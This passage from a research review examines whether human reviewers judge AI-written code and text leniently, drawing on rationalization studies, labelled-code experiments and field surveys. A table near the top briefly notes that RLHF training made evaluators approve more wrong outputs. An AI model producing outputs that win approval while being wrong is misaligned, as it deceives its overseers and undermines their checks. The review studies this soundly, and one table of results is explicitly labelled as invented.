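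The comparison also doesn't show whether users are lenient towards output they have commissioned. These people preferred their own unaided work to their AI-assisted work, but they might have overrated both. To test for leniency, researchers would need to have the user and a stranger judge the same output, with the same known flaws. They would also need to have a user and a stranger judge work that the user had commissioned from a person. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether users are lenient towards AI or towards anything they have asked for.

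### Tested and untested links

Some evidence supports each explanation for leniency, but linking that evidence to the approval of flawed AI work still requires a guess.

| Explanation | What researchers have tested | What remains a guess | What it predicts for flawed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Ease of reading raises belief; AI rewriting raises credibility | Tidiness hides faults in AI code more often than in human code | Tidy work passes more easily under either label |
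| Training on approval | Evaluators approved more wrong outputs after RLHF, in a flawed experiment | Current training has the same effect on reviewers | Outputs pass the usual checks but fail unusual ones |
| Low expectations | People adjust the meaning of "good" to the social group | They do the same for AI and human work | Ratings rise under an AI label, but choices and bug counts don't |
| No point in criticizing | People blame algorithms less and offer fewer ideas after seeing supposed AI work | Reviewers therefore let faults through | Reviewers write fewer comments under an AI label |
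| Ownership | Makers feel less attached to their AI-assisted work | Users still judge it more kindly than a stranger would | Users accept faults that other reviewers reject |

Only low expectations and the pointlessness of criticism predict that the label itself will change people's judgments. Polish and training on approval could lead people to accept a lot of bad AI work without applying a double standard, and better labelling would do little to prevent this. An experiment that gives reviewers code from strangers could easily miss the effect of ownership, because none of the reviewers would have asked for the code.

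## The belief that AI is inevitable

People might also judge AI work leniently because they believe AI will spread whatever they think of it. If everyone presents that spread as certain, objecting to it seems pointless. People then accept what they expect to live with, and they treat its flaws as temporary problems to work around until a better model arrives. A person who reasons this way may expect a great deal of AI in the long run, unlike someone who is lenient because they expect little of a machine.

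Tom Renner makes the first part of this argument in his essay *The sound of inevitability* (2025). He takes the term "inevitabilism" from Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, about companies that collect data on people to predict and influence their behavior. He says inevitabilists claim that the future they foresee is bound to come, so the only sensible response is to prepare for it. They can then dismiss anyone who disagrees as "ignoring reality". Renner thinks technology leaders talk about AI this way, citing former IBM head Ginni Rometty, who said that people who use AI will replace those who don't. He isn't convinced that LLMs are the future, and he insists that people still have a choice.

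Renner criticizes inevitability framing, which presents the spread of AI as certain and leaves only how to adapt to it open for discussion. He doesn't claim that this framing makes anyone accept a bad paragraph or a faulty program. The best evidence on whether people come to accept what they expect to happen is from experiments on elections, tuition fees and traffic laws.

### Making peace with what is coming

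*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each survey began with a forecast, supposedly by experts with an excellent record. Different versions gave Al Gore or George W. Bush a lead of four or eight points, or predicted a tie. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

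Republicans found a Gore presidency more desirable when the forecast made it look likely, and a Bush presidency less desirable when it looked unlikely. Democrats showed the same pattern, though the increase in how desirable they found a Bush presidency could have been due to chance. People who supported neither party did not show the pattern. Kay and colleagues call this rationalization, meaning that people adjust their opinion of an outcome to fit how likely it seems.

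A forecast of votes also tells people what others want, so some participants may have been agreeing with the majority. The second experiment avoided this problem by using a decision made by university trustees. The researchers told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a small or very large increase or decrease in tuition fees. The more likely a very large increase was, the less undesirable students found it. Likelihood made no difference to their opinion of small changes. Students still rated decreases far above increases.

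People apparently rationalize an outcome only if they care about it. If this applies to AI, the belief that AI is inevitable should affect programmers whose jobs it is changing more than people with no stake in it.

But telling people that a change is probably coming can also make them oppose it more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more, another read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who read that the lower limits were certain supported them more, while those who read that they were only likely tended to support them less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

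The researchers then asked 258 Americans how much they valued using a phone while driving. Those who read that a US ban was certain valued phone use less than people who read about no ban. Those who read that a ban was likely but not certain valued phone use more, even when the chance of officials rejecting the ban was "quite small". Reading about a ban in India had no such effects.

These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, in which students softened towards an increase that was only 80% likely. Kay and colleagues gave every group a forecast, so even the 80% group may have been more hostile than students who had heard none. That can't be the whole explanation, because Laurin and colleagues found no difference between reactions to a very likely ban and a somewhat likely one. A tuition increase also doesn't forbid anything, so it may provoke less defiance than a ban.

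If the results on bans apply to AI, telling people that it is inevitable will make them more accepting only if they believe it. A programmer whose company is still deciding whether to require an AI tool might become more attached to writing code by hand, and become more open to the tool only once the decision is final. How the tool is introduced may matter too. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favorably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had too much else on their minds. A busy programmer who finds an AI tool already switched on might accept it more readily than one who has just been told they have no choice.

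### When the change takes effect

Laurin later studied real changes in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles and 50 the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favorably, but both groups were small and consisted of different people.

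Her study of smokers in Ontario was larger and asked the same people twice how much of their smoking they did in various places. Of these, 127 answered the second time two days before the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 answered two days after. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that those who answered after the ban said they had done less of their smoking in the banned places than they had first reported. Those who answered before it didn't change their estimates. The smokers seem to have revised their memories so that the ban would matter less to them.

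Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. After the inauguration, they were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as to have become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration and among those who said they had learned nothing new about him. This ratio doesn't measure how much their views changed, and the survey ended too soon to show whether the change lasted.

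According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin suggests that as a change becomes real, people feel less able to alter it and adjust their feelings instead. That fits a programmer whose employer adopts an AI tool, but not a reviewer who receives an AI-written pull request, because the reviewer can reject it. Similarly, a Democrat who had accepted Bush's presidency could still oppose every bill he signed. For acceptance of AI in general to lead a reviewer to accept a particular faulty change, the reviewer would also have to feel powerless over that change, perhaps because managers were pressing for faster approvals.

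The evidence for rationalization itself is only moderately strong. The experiment on phone bans split its participants into eight groups of about 32, and several important results in the earlier papers barely reached or narrowly missed statistical significance. Kay and colleagues also drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a large replication of a classic test of that theory. People's attitudes changed whether or not they had acted by choice, although the theory predicted that choice would matter. This result weakens the idea of rationalizing the inevitable less than it weakens dissonance theory, because rationalizing the inevitable concerns outcomes that people didn't choose.

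### Attitudes as AI spread

The belief that AI was unstoppable may have narrowed what legislators considered in the US Senate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Yet two of the witnesses, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

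Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to treat a pause as unfeasible. She also notes that industry representatives contradicted themselves by calling AI unstoppable while warning that strict regulation would stall it. Her analysis is one person's interpretation of the testimony, and it can't show what the senators would have considered if nobody had called AI inevitable. Blumenthal's stated reason for doubting a pause was that companies were in a gold rush with no rules. He and his colleagues were holding hearings about what the rules should be, so believing that AI would spread didn't stop them from wanting standards for it.

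People in Switzerland became less accepting of AI between 2022 and 2023, rather than more resigned to it. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI to make seven kinds of decision, including setting an insurance premium, choosing whom to interview for a job and releasing a prisoner, and who should make each decision.

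| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI decision is not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| An AI decision is definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

By the second survey, 96% of people had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. University graduates' acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. If growing familiarity with AI simply made people resigned to it, acceptance should have risen.

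The survey is weaker evidence about how people judge AI's work. Baumann and colleagues asked whether an AI should make decisions, but not whether its decisions were good or whether people thought its spread was inevitable. The fall in acceptance could fit the experiments on speed limits and phone bans if the Swiss saw AI decisions as likely but not yet settled. But an explanation that can account for either a rise or a fall in acceptance is of little use unless researchers also measure how certain people think the change is.

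Some opponents of AI seem unlikely ever to accept it. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes researchers who surveyed Americans and found that most opponents of AI said their views wouldn't change even if it proved safe and beneficial. People can be wrong about how they would react, but reviewers who object to AI on moral grounds have little reason to overlook its mistakes.

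### What a forecast says about the work

A correct forecast that AI will spread is not a reason to approve a particular piece of work. Even if every company soon uses AI to write its payroll software, a given code change could still pay an employee twice. If anything, wide adoption is a reason to review work more carefully, because the kinds of error that reviewers let through will occur more often.

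The belief that AI's flaws are temporary can matter to some decisions. A team that expects much better models next year might sensibly put off building an elaborate system to work around this year's weaknesses. It might also expect a future model to find and fix today's bugs quickly, which would reduce L, the time lost when an error gets through, and so make some checks not worth the time they take.

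But that argument doesn't justify a double standard. A future model that can easily repair an AI's bug can presumably repair the same bug in a colleague's code, so L should fall for both. A later repair also doesn't help a customer who has already lost data. If a tool or a promising beginner is likely to improve, that is a better reason to keep using the tool or employing the beginner than to merge faulty code from either.

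### An experiment on inevitability and flawed work

No published experiment appears to have varied whether AI is presented as inevitable and then measured whether people accept flawed AI work. Two come fairly close. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. The forecasts differed in when AI would arrive, not in how certain its arrival was. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views about government safety nets. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation raised the share of German tax advisors planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, but planning to adopt a tool is different from accepting its mistakes.

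A direct test could combine a label-swap experiment with the method Laurin and colleagues used for speed limits. Programmers would first read one of three articles about their industry. In the first, a complete move to AI-written code would be described as certain, in the second as likely but undecided, and the third would not mention the future. They would then all review the same pull requests, some sound and some with planted faults, with each one labelled as a person's work for some reviewers and as an AI's for others. The articles would have to describe the AI's current abilities in the same words, because readers might otherwise take "everyone will use it" to mean "it works well". The researchers could check for this by having a separate group read the articles and rate how good they think the AI is.

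These invented results show what resignation might look like.

| Article | Flawed changes accepted, AI label | Flawed changes accepted, human label | Leniency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the future | 45% | 43% | 2 points |
| Likely but undecided | 40% | 43% | −3 points |
| Certain | 58% | 46% | 12 points |

The effect of presenting AI as certain is 12 − 2 = 10 points. The human label is needed because gloomy news about the future might make programmers less careful with everyone's code. In the example, acceptance of flawed human work also rises by 3 points after the article about certainty. Without the human label, the whole 13-point rise under the AI label would have been mistaken for leniency towards AI.

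The sound changes would help show how any leniency arose. Reviewers who have come to accept AI's flaws should have a lower threshold for approving changes, while those who believe objecting is pointless might stop looking for faults and so become less sensitive to them. Asking reviewers afterwards to list the faults they noticed would help separate these two explanations.

If each programmer judged one flawed change, such an experiment would need about 780 programmers in each of the four groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Having each person review several changes would reduce that number. Researchers could also run a smaller version inside a company that was about to require an AI tool, testing some programmers just before the requirement took effect and others just after, as Laurin did with the smoking ban. The programmers would probably care more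 about a change in their own jobs than about an article.

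## Experiments on labelled code

Several research groups have asked programmers to judge the same code with and without an AI label. Most found either a penalty for the AI label or no clear difference. Only one measured whether reviewers accept more flawed code when they think an AI wrote it, and it found no such effect.

### Machine-written patches before LLMs

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, ran one of the first experiments, before programmers had LLMs to write code. They put 37 computer science students in a brain scanner with a built-in eye tracker and showed each of them 60 real pull requests from open-source projects. The changes averaged 2.7 lines. Before each one, the students saw a picture of its supposed author for five seconds. The picture showed a man, a woman or a computer, which stood for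 an automated bug-repair tool. Students then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change. The researchers made two versions of the test and gave every pull request a different label in each.

Students accepted 78.0% of the pull requests labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. The machine's rate is 4 points below the average for the two human labels, and Huang and colleagues concluded that people are less likely to accept a machine's work. But most of that gap comes from the high rate for women. The machine's rate is less than 2 points below the men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 574 decisions under each label. The experiment is better evidence that the students favored pull requests labelled as a woman's than that they penalized those labelled as a machine's.

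When the researchers asked the students about bias afterwards, they acknowledged one against machines but not one based on gender, although the author's gender had affected their decisions more. Programmers' own accounts of how they treat AI code may be just as unreliable.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) tracked eye movements and found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they thought a machine had written the patch. The reviewers may have been checking more carefully, or relying on the tests to catch problems.

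### Ratings of the engineer

Gai and colleagues studied a large Chinese technology company that had given all its engineers an AI coding assistant. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes their experiment, in which 1,026 people reviewed identical Python code. Each reviewer was told that a male or female engineer had written it, with or without AI. On an 11-point scale, they rated the engineer's competence at 6.80 on average without AI and 6.18 with it. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, report this as a 9% drop. The effect was fairly small, with a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of −0.31.

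The penalty was about twice as large for women. Using AI lowered a woman's rating by 0.83 points (d = −0.42) and a man's by 0.41 (d = −0.21). Men who hadn't adopted the assistant were the harshest judges, rating a woman 1.79 points lower if she had used AI.

Average ratings of the code with and without AI were within 0.12 points of each other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when told that the engineer had used AI, which LeadDev misreported as a lower rating of the code. This was a disclosure penalty for the author, and it gives no sign that people held AI-assisted code to a higher standard.

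Some of that penalty may be reasonable. If an AI did much of the work, good code is weaker evidence that the engineer is skilled. The researchers, quoted in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, similarly say that using technology for a task suggests a person can't do it alone. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, told LeadDev that engineers who use AI are also more likely to misunderstand their own code. But these reasons don't explain why women should lose twice as much as men for the same code written with the same help. Participants credited male engineers who used AI with 40% of the work on average, and female engineers with 35%, but the difference in the penalty remained after the researchers controlled for this estimated share.

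The penalty came almost entirely from engineers who hadn't adopted the assistant (d = −0.46, compared with −0.02 among those who had). It might therefore fade as more programmers use AI. However, these engineers had chosen whether to use the tool, and after a year only 41% of the company's engineers had tried it. Those who already thought poorly of AI-assisted work were probably less likely to try it, so their opinion could be the reason they didn't use AI rather than a result of not using it.

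The penalty may also discourage people from using AI, which could slow its disappearance. In a survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected little damage to their manager's opinion of them used the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a lot. If fear of the penalty stops people from using AI, and people who don't use AI impose the penalty, then the penalty and the avoidance of AI could sustain each other.

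Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, looked for the penalty at Microsoft. In late 2025, 447 engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code at least occasionally, each reviewed the same four short pieces of code, making 1,788 reviews. The commit message, an author's short description of a change, ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". The researchers also varied the author's job title between Level 1 Engineer, a junior post, and Principal Engineer, a senior one. They matched labels with code at random, so each piece appeared under every combination of AI label and job title.

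The AI sentence had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including how people rated the quality, readability and security of the code, how lazy they thought the author was, whether they would recommend hiring the author, and how many comments they wrote. For competence, d was −0.07, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a penalty even half as large as the one Gai and colleagues had found.

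The engineers did rate the same code lower for quality, readability and security when its author had a junior job title, and they thought the author less competent, by 0.18 standard deviations. This makes the result for AI more convincing, because it shows that the ratings could detect a bias about the author.

But the job title was also easier to notice. It was next to the author's name and photograph in a header that stayed on the screen, while the AI disclosure was at the end of the commit message. Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the disclosure. Of the participants who left written feedback on code with the disclosure, 12% mentioned AI, compared with 3% for code without it, so at least some people had read it.

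If many people missed the sentence, the average would understate its effect on those who saw it. For example, if 40% noticed it and it made no difference to everyone else, the effect on those who noticed would be two and a half times the average. The confidence interval would then no longer rule out a penalty as large as Gai's.

Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers counted comments rather than bugs found, so a comment about a serious bug would have counted the same as a complaint about a variable name. They also didn't ask reviewers whether they would approve the code. The experiment therefore didn't test leniency, though the planted bugs meant it could have.

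### A choice between two patches

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between pieces of code instead of rating them. The participants were 111 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real security flaws in Java programs, they read two patches, chose the better one and explained their choice. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one of the two and an LLM the other, and let them choose again. The patch labelled as the LLM's was the one they had just chosen in half the rounds and the one they had rejected in the other half.

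The researchers analyzed answers from 93 people, after excluding those who refused permission to use their data or failed most of the attention checks.

| Supposed author of the patch chosen first | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |
| LLM | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

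The first row gives a rough idea of how often people switch simply because they have had a second look. The extra switching in the second row, about 11 percentage points, is the attribution bias. The odds of switching were three times as high when people thought an LLM had written their choice. In the end, participants chose the supposedly human patch 55% of the time, where 50% would have meant no preference.

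The method could have distorted the result in either direction. People had just defended their first choice in writing, which probably made them reluctant to change it, so a label shown from the start might have had more effect. But asking them to choose again right after revealing who wrote the code may have suggested that authorship should matter.

Even so, people kept the supposed LLM patch 83% of the time. Only 27% of the explanations for the second choice discussed who had written the patches. Participants who wrote that authorship made no difference had all kept their original choice. One participant who did care, and wasn't sure how the LLM had been prompted, admitted to being "biased to let the human expert patch through". Favouring the human expert is a fairly sensible way for a novice to decide between two patches that look equally good.

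There were only 14 professionals, and they switched four times in total. With so few decisions, a real gap of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed, so the table doesn't show that professionals have no bias.

People may also distinguish between machines. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, gave 72 master's students correct and incorrect patches from automated repair tools. According to Iannone and colleagues, reviewers were more willing to accept patches from a specialized security tool than from a general one. Reviewers might also react differently to the name of a model they admire than to a vague label like "an LLM".

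All the patches in Iannone's experiment had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked them by hand. None had a known fault, so the experiment can't show how people treat flawed AI work. A reviewer who prefers a human patch when both seem sound might still miss a bug in an LLM patch shown on its own.

### How people read labelled code

A label could affect how carefully people check code without changing their opinion of it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 people from 20 software organizations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers had added some faults. In some files, a highlighted comment credited certain passages to a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompt supposedly used to produce them. Other participants saw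 the same passages without the label.

Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds (a third) to the time spent on one six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) to the time spent on a 25-line passage. It made little difference for passages that people could read quickly. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, and found that the label didn't change the length of the jumps.

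This is evidence against the idea that reviewers skim code because an AI wrote it. But the highlighting may have attracted attention whatever the comment was about. The prompt also gave people more to check. Of the 32 participants, 14 used it in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to highlight some passages in the same way and credit them to a human programmer, with that person's instructions attached.

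In interviews afterwards, 20 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria, and 12 described using different ones. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic but poor style, and looked for style problems. Those who trusted it less looked for errors in the logic.

One test manager described something close to the leniency towards AI that people complain about. The manager expected fewer logical errors from AI than from humans, and reported paying little attention to AI-labelled code unless there was time to spare. Yet the eye tracker showed that the manager spent more time on the AI-labelled passages. A game developer was more lenient towards people, and would assume there was a reason for oddly complex code if a human had written it, but would find the same code strange if it came from an AI.

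Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether participants found the faults. They cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but people can also look longer at code because they don't understand it.

Tang and colleagues gave 28 people LLM-generated code to check and repair, told only some of them where it came from, and measured both their performance and their attention. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) write in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that those who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. Khojah and colleagues report that the eyes of those who knew also moved more often between the code and its comments.

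If reviewers relaxed when they knew an AI was involved, the informed group should have done worse. But the study is small, and its participants had to repair the code, so they couldn't simply approve it. It also compared people who were told about the AI with people who were told nothing. Without a group who thought a person had written the code, the study can't show whether people would have been equally careful with a colleague's work.

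### Accepting incorrect revisions

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on leniency. On sites such as GitHub, someone can answer a reviewer's comment by proposing a specific revision to the code, which others can accept or reject. The researchers showed 385 participants such a revision and asked whether they would accept it. They varied whether the revision was labelled as a human's or an AI's and whether the surrounding code was simple or complex. The researchers also knew whether each revision was correct.

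They could therefore count what they call over-compliance (accepting an incorrect revision) separately from under-compliance (rejecting a correct one). The difference in over-compliance between the two labels is the leniency effect, and the difference in under-compliance tests Silva's complaint that programmers are too hard on AI code.

The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but the complexity of the code did. People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and the researchers found no good evidence that this depended on the label.

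That counts against a large leniency effect, but the experiment could have missed a smaller one. If each person made one decision and half of them saw an incorrect revision, about 96 people would have judged incorrect revisions under each label. With groups of that size, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a leniency effect of about 20 percentage points. To detect a 10-point effect as reliably, the researchers would have needed about 390 people in each group. A 10-point effect would still matter to a company that reviews thousands of changes a month.

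An average effect near zero could also hide opposite reactions. If programmers who like AI accepted 8 percentage points more of its incorrect revisions and those who dislike it accepted 8 points fewer, the effects would cancel out in an evenly mixed group. This is worth checking because the penalty in Gai's experiment depended heavily on whether the judge used AI. But judges who used AI were neutral towards other AI users, not favorable, so there is no evidence yet that people who like AI are more lenient.

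The result on complexity suggests another explanation for the complaint about leniency. If programmers use AI mostly for the complicated parts of a program, reviewers will let through more of the AI's mistakes because complicated code is hard to judge. They would do the same for a colleague who took on those parts. Hiding the author's name wouldn't help, but splitting the work into simpler pieces might.

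The task was also easier than most code review. Participants judged one proposed revision, and a comment explained what was wrong with the original code. A reviewer with a thousand-line pull request has to decide which parts to examine, and a label may affect that decision more than it affects a judgment of a few lines.

### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain their results.

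| Experiment | AI's supposed role | What people did | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Sole author | Accepted or rejected small changes | Acceptance 1.7 points lower than for men, 6.3 lower than for women |
| Gai and colleagues | Assistant | Rated the engineer and the code | Lower rating for the engineer (d = −0.31) but not for the code |
| Butler and colleagues | Assistant | Rated the engineer and the code | None detected (d = −0.07 for competence) |
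| Iannone and colleagues | Sole author | Chose between two patches | Switching 10.8 points higher |
| Khojah and colleagues | Author of marked passages | Reviewed files | Longer reading, same scanning |
| Singh and colleagues | Source of a revision | Accepted or rejected the revision | None with statistical support |

Butler and colleagues suggest that reviewers may object less to a person who uses AI as a tool than to an AI working alone, because a person is still responsible for the code. This explanation fits their own result and Iannone's, but not the penalty that Gai and colleagues found for engineers who had AI assistance. Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted an AI agent working alone more than a person who admitted using AI. None of the experiments on code compared the two roles directly. A study could do so simply by labelling the same change "written by an AI agent" for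 some reviewers and "written by an engineer using AI" for others.

The reviewers' own use of AI is a better-supported explanation. Within Gai's experiment, where everything else was the same, the penalty disappeared among people who had adopted the assistant. The lack of a penalty at Microsoft fits this explanation. However, the Microsoft engineers worked for a different company in a different country, and each saw both AI and human labels. Seeing both may have led some to guess the purpose of the experiment and try to be fair. Gai's participants each judged only one engineer, so they had no such comparison to alert them to the purpose.

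It also matters whether people judge the code or its author. In Gai's experiment, the same people marked down the engineer but not the code. A company that looked only at how its engineers rate each other might conclude that they were biased against AI code, when they were biased only against the people who submitted it. It could also wrongly conclude that its code reviews were sound, since engineers who don't think less of a colleague for using AI may still be too quick to approve the code.

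The bias against AI code that Iannone found may depend partly on participants having to choose between two nearly equal options, as with the encyclopedia paragraphs. In most code reviews, the reviewer sees only one version of a change and decides whether it is good enough. Singh's participants made that kind of decision, and the label had no clear effect.

Finally, the label can't affect people who don't notice it. Iannone's participants saw a separate page stating who had supposedly written the patches just before they chose again, so they could hardly have missed it. Khojah's label was highlighted in the code. Butler's was one plain sentence, which is closer to how programmers usually disclose AI use. A conspicuous label is better for finding out whether reviewers have a bias, but an ordinary one better shows how much that bias affects their daily work. An experiment could do both by showing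 the same code with each kind of label and asking reviewers afterwards who they thought had written it.

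## What reviewers do with generated code in real projects

In the experiments on labelled code, people reviewed short pieces of code for researchers and never had to maintain the result. Records from real projects show how reviewers behave when they have a queue of changes and must maintain what they approve. But the AI-written and human-written changes in these records differ in more than authorship, so reviewers may treat them differently because of the code itself.

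### Reviewers' own accounts

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Almost two-thirds (64.9%) had less initial trust in the AI-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. When the researchers asked directly, 61.1% said they needed more evidence to approve an AI-written change, and 11.3% said they needed less.

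The table gives some of their other answers. The last three rows show what people usually do when part of a change is probably fine but they don't have time to verify it.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behavior are usually enough for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases oneself is usually enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
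| Approve, and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Refuse approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Reviewers say they set a higher bar for accepting AI-written code and check it more carefully. For complicated logic, they report more often running or inspecting the tests (65.0%, against 52.1% for human-written code) and rewriting part of the code themselves (20.5% against 11.1%). If they act as they say, the leniency effect is negative, meaning that they are stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code.

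People can be wrong about their own habits, though, as the students in the brain-scanner experiment were about their biases. The survey may also have attracted people with strong views about AI code. Rahman and colleagues had nearly 3,900 email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses.

The stricter treatment may be justified. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, 29.7% that nobody was accountable for the code, and 27.2% that it was needlessly complex or duplicated existing code. In a survey of 239 practitioners, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026) found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a change. Reviewers were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, was supported by good evidence,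 and had someone who would take responsibility for it.

The typical respondent rated their trust in AI-written pull requests one point lower on a five-point scale, whatever their experience of reviewing AI-written code. In Gai's experiment, by contrast, engineers who used AI themselves barely marked down others for using it. Reviewing an agent's work may not build trust the way using one does.

### Duplicated code and polite comments

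*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), by Huang, Chen and colleagues, provides the closest thing to direct field evidence that reviewers overlook flaws in AI code. (This is a different Huang from the one who led the brain-scanner experiment.) They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by AI agents and by people, to find out whether agents write new functions that do the same thing as existing ones. Such duplicates may work well at first, but if a programmer later fixes a bug in the original function without knowing about the copy, the bug will remain in the copy.

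Duplicates are hard to find automatically because an agent may write the same logic with different names and structure. Huang and colleagues used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the functions are, with 1 meaning that the vectors point the same way. The redundancy score of a pull request is the highest similarity between any function it adds and any function already in the project:

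score = max cos(v(f), v(g)), over all new functions f and existing functions g

For example, if a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.15, 0.30 and 0.85, its score is 0.85. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because one bad duplicate can cause trouble even if the rest of the code is original. They left out functions that the author had only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people.

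A program that classifies emotions in text detected more neutral and joyful language, and less anger and disgust, in reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests than in their comments on people's. Huang and colleagues infer that AI code looks so plausible that reviewers become less vigilant and check whether it works but not whether it duplicates other code.

The evidence doesn't establish this. The researchers measured redundancy in 617 pull requests from a single project, crewAI, but emotion in 3,858 pull requests from many Python projects. They didn't check whether the pull requests with the most duplication got the friendliest comments, or whether reviewers approved them. They also didn't match the agents' tasks with the people's. If agents more often built new features while people fixed bugs, agents would have added more functions, which would raise the chance of a high maximum redundancy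 score.

The emotion classifier is poorly suited to code review because its developers trained it on general English. It might detect anger in a harmless request to kill a process. It also found more sadness in comments on agents' work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers were simply pleased with that work.

Even an accurate measure of politeness wouldn't measure approval. A reviewer can calmly write "please use the existing function" and refuse to merge the change until the agent does. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a formatting error, compared with 2% of human comments on people's pull requests. Commands like these sound neutral whatever the reviewer thinks of the code.

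The higher redundancy in crewAI is still a good reason to check agents' work for duplicated code. Some reviewers evidently do, since duplication was among the complaints in Rahman's survey. To show that reviewers are lenient toward agents, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers object to equally serious duplicates from agents and from people.

### Approvals that rise with experience

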